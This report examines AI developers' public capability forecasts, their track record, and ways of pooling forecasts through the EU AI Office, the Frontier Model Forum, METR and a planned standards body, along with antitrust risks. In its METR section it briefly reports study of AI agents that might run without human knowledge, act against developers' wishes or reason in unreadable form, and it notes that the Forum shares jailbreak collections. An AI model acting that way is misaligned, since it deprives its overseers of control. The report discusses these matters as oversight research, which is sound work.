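In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House recommendations on AI policy. It wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but made a weaker claim in the submission itself, that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own and to run as millions of copies.

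*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in autumn 2025, presents these wordings side by side. None of them includes a probability, so the analysis assumes that Anthropic meant about 50%. Its author's own estimate is about 6%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, that would be weak evidence about who forecasts better, because the 6% forecast makes this outcome only about 1.9 times as likely as the 50% forecast does. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the 50% forecast makes that outcome about eight times as likely as the 6% forecast does.

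The author proposed counting Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of three things: automate AI research almost entirely, do the same for remote scientific work in most relevant fields, or automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The first should be fairly easy to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. By this test, the forecast is still open.

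To find earlier signs, the author compressed *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast progress, to fit Anthropic's date. On that timeline, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks by June 2026, and automate research engineering almost fully by December. The author expected much slower progress, with AI systems managing tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026.

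Progress has been faster than the author expected. METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. The author extrapolated METR's trend to 16 hours by the end of 2026, but in June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* already cited a METR result of "at least" 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The true figure could be higher, because 16 hours is near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. By the author's rough conversion, 16 hours on METR's tasks corresponds to about eight hours of real engineering work inside an AI company, which is still far short of two weeks.

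In November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) described a newer METR report, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in previous years. Researchers estimate that growing use of AI in research and development could explain about 80% of the acceleration. The Redwood author had doubted that AI would greatly speed up AI progress before it could fully automate engineering.

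### The share of code that AI writes

In the same month as Anthropic's submission, Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months.

The six months in Amodei's 90% forecast ended in September 2025. Redwood Research judged soon afterwards that the forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic would probably have reported passing 90% if it had done so, so Amodei seems to have been at least several months too early even about his own company. He also did not specify whose code he meant, and most companies probably rely on AI less than Anthropic does.

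An intermediary would learn little about capability from even an accurate forecast of the share of code that AI writes. In autumn 2025, when Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### OpenAI's research goals

OpenAI aims to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company plans around these internal goals but "absolutely may be quite wrong about" the dates. Redwood Research found it unclear to what extent the 2028 date was a prediction rather than just an ambitious goal.

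In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so the claim still needs an outside check. A company can also meet a date by moving people and computing power to the project, in which case meeting it shows commitment more than forecasting skill.

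### Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI can design and develop its own successor without human help. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet", but added that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

On 2 November, Anthropic went further in a revised prospectus for its planned share sale, stating that, based on its internal assessments and its expectations for future models, it may soon reach a level defined in its own safety policy. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) translates the passage.

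This statement comes closer than the others to disclosing a private capability forecast, because Anthropic refers openly to what it expects of its unreleased models. But it includes no probability and no date beyond "soon", and Anthropic wrote the definition that would determine whether the forecast came true. The warning also appears in the prospectus's list of risks, where a company may include things it considers fairly unlikely.

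In the same passage, Anthropic admits that it noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only after it happened. Developers can evidently have all the internal data and still be slow to see where their own progress is heading.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Standing in November 2026 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Open until July 2027 | Nobody yet |
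| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei, March 2025 | Missed | Redwood Research |
| AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026 | Amodei, March 2025 | Apparently missed, even at Anthropic | Inferred from Anthropic's own figure |
| Automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI | Open | Nobody yet |
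| Recursive self-improvement "soon" | Anthropic, November 2026 | Open, with no deadline | Nobody yet |

Only three of these dates have passed. One forecast was too early, another was hedged but probably too early, and the third came true, according to the company. Three forecasts are too few to show that developers tend to predict early dates, especially since bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones.

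### Whether outsiders did better

Outsiders have instead underestimated progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute writes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Redwood author's forecast for the end of 2026 also looks too slow on METR's measure.

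This does not show that developers forecast better, because the two groups answered different questions. We cannot tell from this whether an expert who predicted too low a benchmark score was further off than an executive who predicted too early a date for powerful AI.

Some of the developers' public forecasts also require no inside knowledge. In June, Anthropic wrote that if the trend held, AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. It based this on a doubling time of about four months and on METR's published results, which showed Claude Opus 4.6 doing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours in early 2026. Anyone can extend that trend from March to get about 57 hours (seven working days) by December 2026 and about 11 working weeks a year later. To show that inside knowledge improves its forecasts, a developer would have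 to predict where progress will depart from the trend.

### What employees foresaw at other companies

There is better evidence on how employees forecast their own company's results. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials, where staff traded on questions such as next week's car sales. The detailed figures here come from a 2013 draft by the same authors.

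The markets were more accurate than the companies' own experts. The markets' average squared error was about a quarter lower for Ford's weekly sales and for demand for Google's products, and 8% to 9% lower for the economic figures the third firm followed. Ford's sample was small, and a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. Both the traders and the experts were insiders, so these comparisons don't test whether employees forecast better than outsiders.

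Google's staff were too optimistic mainly about whether teams would finish projects on time. They overestimated the chance of this by about 24 percentage points, after allowing for other biases. They showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and they leaned towards pessimism about outside news. Much of a capability forecast concerns whether a company's own project will succeed on schedule, so AI developers' staff may have the same bias even when they are sincere.

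A project's team members and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, favoured optimistic outcomes for the project and earned no reliable profit. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. An intermediary might therefore get better forecasts from experienced staff outside the team training the model, if they can see its results.

The optimism at Google essentially disappeared over the two and a half years of data, as experienced traders bet against it and less successful ones stopped trading. It also varied with the company's share price, and staff briefly priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher after the shares rose by 2%. Optimism may vary similarly among employees of an AI company that is about to sell shares.

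Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. If OpenAI sets its goals the same way, its goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028 does not mean it is nearly certain to have one by then.

Managers do not always welcome accurate forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked to have a prediction market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure.

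A later prediction market at Google did cover AI models. In Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, one of the market's organisers recalls asking staff how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) Google's next LaMDA language model would have. The organiser eventually realised that executives would rather have known this about OpenAI's next GPT model. Executives who want to know about rivals' models have some reason to join a scheme that gives them access to rivals' forecasts.

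### From public statements to private beliefs

A company's public forecast may not match what its staff believe. The Redwood Research author knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI as soon as the company's official date. The author thought many others there expected it only somewhat later. If that is right, the official date reflected the earliest forecasts within the company.

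Fortune notes that when Anthropic published its account of fast progress in June, it was preparing to go public and urging an industry-wide pause. Its audience therefore included both investors and lawmakers, and the same forecast could make the company look more valuable and the pause more urgent. Anthropic may still have believed the whole account.

### A test of the insiders' advantage

There appears to be no published test of how much inside information improves forecasts of AI capabilities. An intermediary could run one by writing questions about each developer's next model, such as whether it will pass a stated score on a named test within six months. An outside evaluator would run the tests, and four sources would answer the same questions in advance:

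| Source of forecasts | Information available |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Internal results and plans |
| Outside forecasters, chosen at random from a pool | Public information, plus the developer's internal results under a non-disclosure agreement |
| The rest of the pool | Public information only |
| A simple formula | Past public scores, continued along their trend |

Comparing the accuracy of the two outside groups would show how much the internal results improve forecasts. If the staff did worse than outsiders who had seen the same results, optimism or an outside stake could be the reason. The intermediary could also check whether each group's probabilities were too high or too low on average, and compare them with the company leaders' public statements on the same questions. Staff answers would have to stay sealed until the tests were over, or staff might write them with investors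 in mind.

The test would usually need about 200 unrelated questions to detect insiders' advantage if outsiders had an average squared error of 0.20, insiders had one of 0.15, and the gap on a single question typically varied by 0.25 around its average. Five developers that each answered ten questions a quarter would reach that number in a year, but results for the same model tend to be correlated, so two or three years is more realistic.

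Developers could get a quicker answer from their own archives. An auditor could select old planning documents and extract every dated prediction about a model that is now public. The company could then compare those predictions with what outside forecasters predicted at the time. This would reveal little about current models. The auditor would have to choose the documents, because a company could otherwise hand over only the forecasts that proved accurate.

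## What developers have so far given to shared bodies

Frontier developers have given several outside bodies private information, mostly test results, reports of attacks and answers to an evaluator's questions. Only the European Union's AI Office is known to have discussed collecting their forecasts.

### Europe's timeline estimates

The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Each of them writes a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each tier. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the framework must also estimate, for every risk that has tiers, when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. The word "have" seems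 to cover models that the company never sells.

A tier can be precise enough to make a good forecasting question. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, the cyber tier begins when a model has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company could forecast a 20% chance of reaching this tier by June 2027 and a 60% chance by December 2027, and an evaluator could later check whether the company had reached it.

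But the code accepts either a probability distribution or a simple range of dates. A company that privately sees a 90% chance of reaching the tier by June 2027 could therefore write "between 2027 and 2030". That range would probably be correct, but it would leave out the important information that the company thinks it very likely to reach the tier by June 2027.

The company estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having such a model, and companies could interpret that phrase differently. Suppose two companies both see a 10% chance of reaching the tier by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. One might report mid-2027 as the earliest plausible date, while the other reports the end of 2028. Their estimates would differ by 18 months even though their forecasts were the same.

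Companies can also influence their forecasts through their choice of tiers, which METR's template lets them define. Suppose a company's best model can handle eight-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months. The company would honestly forecast reaching its next tier in four months if that tier begins at 16 hours, but in about 13 months if it begins at 80. A company that wanted to avoid attention could therefore set its next tier high and forecast it truthfully. Averaging forecasts from companies with different tiers would also be meaningless, so a pool would need common questions.

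Companies have to justify their estimates and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These explanations would help an intermediary more than a date alone, because the intermediary could compare the assumptions with a developer's spending on computing power.

The code also offers companies some reassurance. The AI Act requires the AI Office to treat their submissions as confidential, and the office will understand information about their future plans as "subject to change". This allowance is fair because companies do delay and cancel models, but a company that deliberately gave a late date could also use it as an excuse when its model arrived early.

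These estimates may also be out of date by the time someone reads them. In METR's template, the company reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if something important changes. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

Measure 3.1 of the code lists another kind of forecast, of general trends, as one way for companies to gather information that doesn't depend on a particular AI model. Such forecasts would mostly describe conditions common to the whole industry. In the quantity models, firms were less willing to share that kind of information than information about their own costs.

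### The plan to pool the estimates

Companies that signed the code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At the meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave an introduction, and participants discussed how signatories could forecast together. Each company would answer questions individually, perhaps twice a year, and the organisers would pool and anonymise the answers.

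Signatories asked about the frequency of the exercise and about compliance. A company might ask about compliance because it hopes to get credit for answering or because it fears the AI Office will use its answers against it.

With only two rounds a year, a track record would build up slowly, and the organisers would need to record privately who gave each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute could keep this record and give the AI Office only the combined result. Developers would then have less to fear, but the AI Office would have to rely on the institute to notice if any developer was consistently wrong.

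The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the timeline estimates. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not on the list.

Many of the signatories are small or specialised companies with no frontier model to forecast. The safety chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for the most advanced models. The pool might therefore be the six large companies above and xAI, without Meta. Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they would then have to find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

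There seems to be no public record of a first round of forecasts, or of a final decision by the AI Office on their format. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting of 17 July without mentioning forecasts. Participants discussed copyright, how to monitor models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses cover cases where a company might advance its own models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

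Marginal-risk clauses would make it riskier to share the pooled forecast with the companies that contributed to it. If the forecast showed that several rivals expected to reach a dangerous tier within months, a company might start preparing to match them before any of them had reached it, which is the danger the race models describe.

The AI Office also studies AI progress itself. In November it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and called for a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. Such a unit could use developers' forecasts and spot any that made no sense.

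### Forecasts for a regulator that can fine

Since the March meeting, the AI Office has gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests are legally binding, and companies may be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

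One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

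Companies may therefore see voluntary forecasting as an easy way to stay on good terms with the regulator. But any plausible forecast would serve that purpose. A developer that reported 40% while believing 70% would run little risk unless investigators found the 70% estimate in its files.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about their computing power and test results. That capacity would help the AI Office check some of the evidence behind a timeline estimate, though not the estimate itself.

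Seven large developers have signed the code, accepting in principle that they should forecast when their models will become more dangerous. This is the clearest sign so far that rivals might contribute to a common forecast, but it is a weak one, because a company can meet the requirement with a wide range of dates and can decide whether to use a joint forecast. No one has yet tested whether the companies would tell the AI Office what they really believe.

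### The Frontier Model Forum

Some developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, its members can exchange information about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate the models, and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Progress Update* gives examples, including capabilities related to biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that act autonomously.

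A member could perhaps use the agreement to warn others about a model still in training, but the update doesn't list forecasts among the things that members share. Its examples of what they have actually shared include security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts or other techniques that get around a model's safeguards), and safety protocols.

Members have less reason to lie about a jailbreak than about a forecast. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model, so it would soon notice a fake. The sender also reveals very little about its next product. It may even benefit if its rivals fix the problem, since a serious misuse of one company's model could lead to stricter rules for everyone. A warning about an upcoming model's cyber capabilities would be much harder to check, and rivals would learn far more from it about the sender's plans.

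The forum says that its members have successfully shared the information the agreement covers, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Its update does not give the number of reports or name the companies that made them, so one company could have supplied most of the jailbreaks while the others mainly read them. The update also does not describe any case in which a member warned the others about a dangerous new capability.

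The forum plans to offer information-sharing to other frontier developers and to build more channels to governments. Both would help developers share forecasts, because the forum already has procedures for exchanging confidential information while protecting trade secrets and complying with competition law. But an organisation that belongs to the developers would have little power to punish one for withholding its forecasts.

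The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in 2026 members also used the forum to share information about attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, so the account of their role depends on unnamed sources.

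The companies have strong commercial reasons to cooperate against unauthorised distillation. According to one unnamed source, US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. When one company describes a suspicious pattern of queries, its rivals can look for the pattern in their own records and may catch the same copier. Each company therefore gains from sharing, and false reports would be fairly easy to spot.

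Even so, the companies share only limited information about distillation, partly because they are unsure what competition law allows. This sharing mainly harms outsiders, so it doesn't show that the companies would be open about themselves. The forum's members might be more willing to pool forecasts of Chinese developers' progress than of their own. Those forecasts would be of some use to governments but would contain much less inside information.

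### How METR questioned four companies

METR obtained much more sensitive information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside frontier companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which models work through a problem before answering). The companies also shared non-public information about those models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and trends in the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It published a joint report in May, after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose.

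Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process, describes its limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about the risk, then design questions to fill in its parts. Each question needed an obvious connection to the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR could ask, for example, whether a model reasoned in a form humans couldn't read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Cotra says this left no room to discover problems METR had not already thought of.

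The companies' contacts passed the questionnaire to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. METR eventually received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". A friend of hers compared the exercise to auditing a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints.

An intermediary that asked for forecasts by questionnaire would probably have the same experience. An engineer might write 70%, a manager might change it to "likely", and a lawyer might change that to "possible". Each change might seem harmless to the person making it, but the intermediary could learn almost nothing from the final answer.

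For months, only a very small group at METR could see all the information behind the report, because the companies had not yet decided what to redact. When METR could discuss it with more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed. An intermediary that kept developers' forecasts secret would have the same difficulty, since it could ask very few outside experts whether the forecasts made sense.

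The companies kept considerable control over what became public. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

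Four rival companies were willing to show METR their best internal models even though they had no right to approve the joint report or its conclusions about the industry. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date, and made minor corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed companies' approval before publishing.

But a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers can't tell whether any other company joined and then withdrew, so they don't know how willing the industry as a whole was to take part. As in Dye's exception, outsiders could infer nothing from a company's silence, because a company with bad news could have left without anyone outside METR learning that it had taken part.

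METR could test the models it received, so the companies would have found it hard to understate what those models could do, provided they handed over their best ones. METR had less opportunity to check their written answers. For example, all four companies said they did not use architectures that let a model reason in something other than ordinary language. This may well be true, but Cotra does not say that METR inspected their code to confirm it.

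The information about trends in the pace of progress came closest to a capability forecast, though METR does not report asking the companies to predict their next models' test results. METR itself predicted that rogue AI agents would become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. Officials would similarly make their own predictions under Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal for the UK.

METR tentatively plans to run a similar exercise in late 2026. It could then ask each company how well its next model would do on METR's own tests, and test that model in the following round. If four companies each answered ten questions, METR would have 40 forecasts to score. A company could still influence the results by choosing which model to hand over, but METR would control the questions and the tests.

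### What an evaluator inside the company could see

An evaluator working inside a company can learn things the company would not put in a formal answer. In a separate exercise started by an Anthropic employee, a METR staff member joined Anthropic to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Planned Obsolescence recounts that he kept his findings from the rest of METR for three weeks, even in meetings with his own manager.

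Anthropic later promised to make this kind of access permanent. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes Amodei's September announcement that the company would give third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access. If this included planning documents, an evaluator could compare the forecasts Anthropic's staff gave their managers with those the company gave an outside body. That comparison would test truthfulness more directly than anything developers have yet agreed to, but the evaluator would need permission to say whether the forecasts matched.

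Cotra would ideally go much further. She likes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for the US and China to let each other see almost all AI research. Outside scientists could then look at training code and experiments without explaining in advance what they were looking for. She admits that companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and she expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

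### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning another common body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

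Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. Their model for the authority (SAFA) is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would have no government supervisor under the reported plan, and it is not clear what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

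*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, gives the most detailed description of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also decide how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Forecasting is not among the reported tasks.

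These tasks could still make forecasts easier to share. SAFA would set standards for deciding which models need assessment, and developers could base the common questions in a forecast pool on those standards. All three companies could then estimate when their next model would reach the same threshold, instead of each choosing its own. Accredited auditors could check the results.

Developers may also have reason to influence the thresholds. A company that expected its next model to do well on a cyber test might argue for a different test or a higher limit. SAFA would need some independence from its founders to resist this. LIBOR's administrator, also an industry body, failed to protect the rate from the banks that submitted estimates.

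In late September a working group was still discussing who might lead SAFA. The possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, but nobody had yet formally approached some of them. The group hadn't decided how companies would join, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public concern.

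### Which companies took part

The same three companies appear in all four cases:

| Company | Signed the EU safety chapter | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | Named in METR's report | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
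| xAI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of the evidence that developers will share information with a common body comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Leaders at all three have called for common safety standards, so these companies may be unusually willing to cooperate. An intermediary that attracted only them would receive forecasts from three of the most important developers but could miss an unexpected advance by Meta, xAI or a Chinese company.

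Meta's record is more informative because it is mixed. ETV Bharat reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Yet Meta gave METR access to its best internal models. METR could not fine Meta, and Meta could have left the pilot without the public knowing. Signing the EU code, which Meta did not do, would have meant making commitments to a regulator. Meta may have had other reasons for these choices, including objections to the code unrelated to forecasts. But its behaviour fits that of a company that shares more when the recipient has less power over it.

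## Legal risks of sharing forecasts

A developer's lawyers may tell it to send nothing, even if it fully trusts the intermediary. Exchanging plans with rivals can break competition law, and investors who sue the developer can use a private forecast as evidence. Careful design removes much of the risk if forecasts go only to a government, but much less if rivals receive information back from the intermediary.

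### Why exchanging plans can be illegal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can break it by agreeing to exchange information, even if they don't agree on prices or output, because companies that know each other's plans may compete less hard. Courts usually weigh the harm from an exchange against its benefits. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let a case proceed against oil companies that had pooled salary data with a consultant's help. The court considered the market's structure, how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them.

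Suppose five developers expect to release their next models in 3, 6, 7, 8 and 11 months, and an intermediary tells them all that the average is 7. The first developer can use its own figure to work out that the other four average 8 months. It might then hold its model back for a while without much fear of losing its lead. If it spends the extra time on safety tests, the scheme's supporters will have got what they hoped for. But the developer's customers will also have waited longer for a better model, which is the kind of harm competition law exists to prevent.

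The US Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 it ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers would therefore have a stronger legal position if they justified sharing forecasts as a way to prepare safeguards rather than as a way to slow the race among them.

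In September 2026, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on public statements their leaders made on a single day. A file of private release dates would give the plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

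Using an intermediary does not remove the antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same software company. The court noted that each hotel allegedly knew its competitors were doing the same. Another appeals court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025, so the law is unsettled.

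### What US agencies allow

American companies used to have rough guidelines for sharing data safely. In health care guidance from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs that met certain conditions. A third party had to run it, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. The results also had to keep anyone from identifying individual answers. Other industries followed these guidelines too. An average of five developers' answers would have just met the conditions on number and share, at 20% each, but a forecast of next year's release would not have met the condition on the age of the data.

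The two agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Justice Department said the withdrawal had "left stakeholders without guidance". The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and it does not seem to have appeared by late November.

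The Justice Department's settlement with Agri Stats is the best current guide to its views on intermediaries. Agri Stats collected data on prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounts and sold it back to them in detailed reports. The processors accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broiler chickens, according to the campaign group Economic Liberties. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) explains the concern that processors could use rivals' production decisions to set their own output and compete less.

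The government sued Agri Stats in 2023 and proposed a settlement in May 2026, which a Minnesota court had approved by September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) sets out the main terms. Agri Stats may not share non-public prices among processors, or most data about a single company or plant. Its information must be at least 45 days old on average, and the company must sell most of that information to anyone who wants it. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* adds that data reflecting production decisions must be at least 90 days old and that a monitor will supervise the company for seven years.

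The settlement binds only Agri Stats, which admitted nothing, and a court could judge another scheme differently. It also concerns meat prices, not warnings about dangerous technology. Still, it shows which features the government objected to when an intermediary shared information among a few large rivals.

### What EU law allows

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors are stricter about future plans. Under the guidelines, for example, exchanging information about intended commercial strategy, future production capacity or future product features that matter to consumers can be illegal without proof of any effect on the market. A developer's expected release date and capability level could count as such information. Courts also presume that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market uses them.

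In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that companies can break the law by exchanging information, even if they do nothing else together. The banks had shared, among other things, their intentions on future lending terms. EU officials take the same view of pooled data. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Commission's competition department said officials can pursue collusion through algorithms without showing a formal agreement.

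Under the guidelines, sharing data raises fewer concerns when the data is combined so thoroughly that nobody can easily recognise one company's figures. The guidelines give no fixed age at which information becomes harmless, and they suggest that an independent trustee could handle the raw data. This would help the forecast pool that the AI Office has discussed with developers. But the office's invitation would not by itself make an exchange lawful, because EU competition law still applies when an authority only encourages companies to act.

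### Five developers and an average

An intermediary could reduce the risk of sending five developers an average, but most of the changes would also make the scheme less useful:

| Feature | Higher risk | Lower risk | What the safer choice costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Release dates and capability levels of each company's next model | Whether any company's model will pass a named test | Less detail about when and where to prepare |
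| Age | Results returned at once | Results returned months later | Less warning |
| Detail | Exact averages, or figures by company | Wide ranges | Less precision |
| Contributors | A few companies with most of the market | Many companies, none dominant | Few developers exist |
| Recipients | Only the contributing rivals | A government alone, or everyone | Rivals have less reason to join |

Release dates are the easiest part of a forecast to leave out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of release timing, model capabilities and training investment as a greater antitrust risk than reports of attacks or weaknesses in models. A testing institute that knew the chance of some model passing a cyber test by June could prepare almost as well without knowing which company planned to release in May.

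The age limits in the Agri Stats settlement work best for information about past events. A delay helps less with forecasts, because they may still describe future plans when rivals read them. For example, if a developer states in January that it will release a model in December, rivals who read the statement in April still learn about a future plan.

The hardest conflict is over who should see the pooled result. Developers have more reason to join a pool if only contributors see the result, as in some economic models. But the official then leading the Justice Department's antitrust division called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but think it too sensitive for the broader market. Publishing the average forecast would meet that objection, but rivals would still see it and might respond by speeding up their own development.

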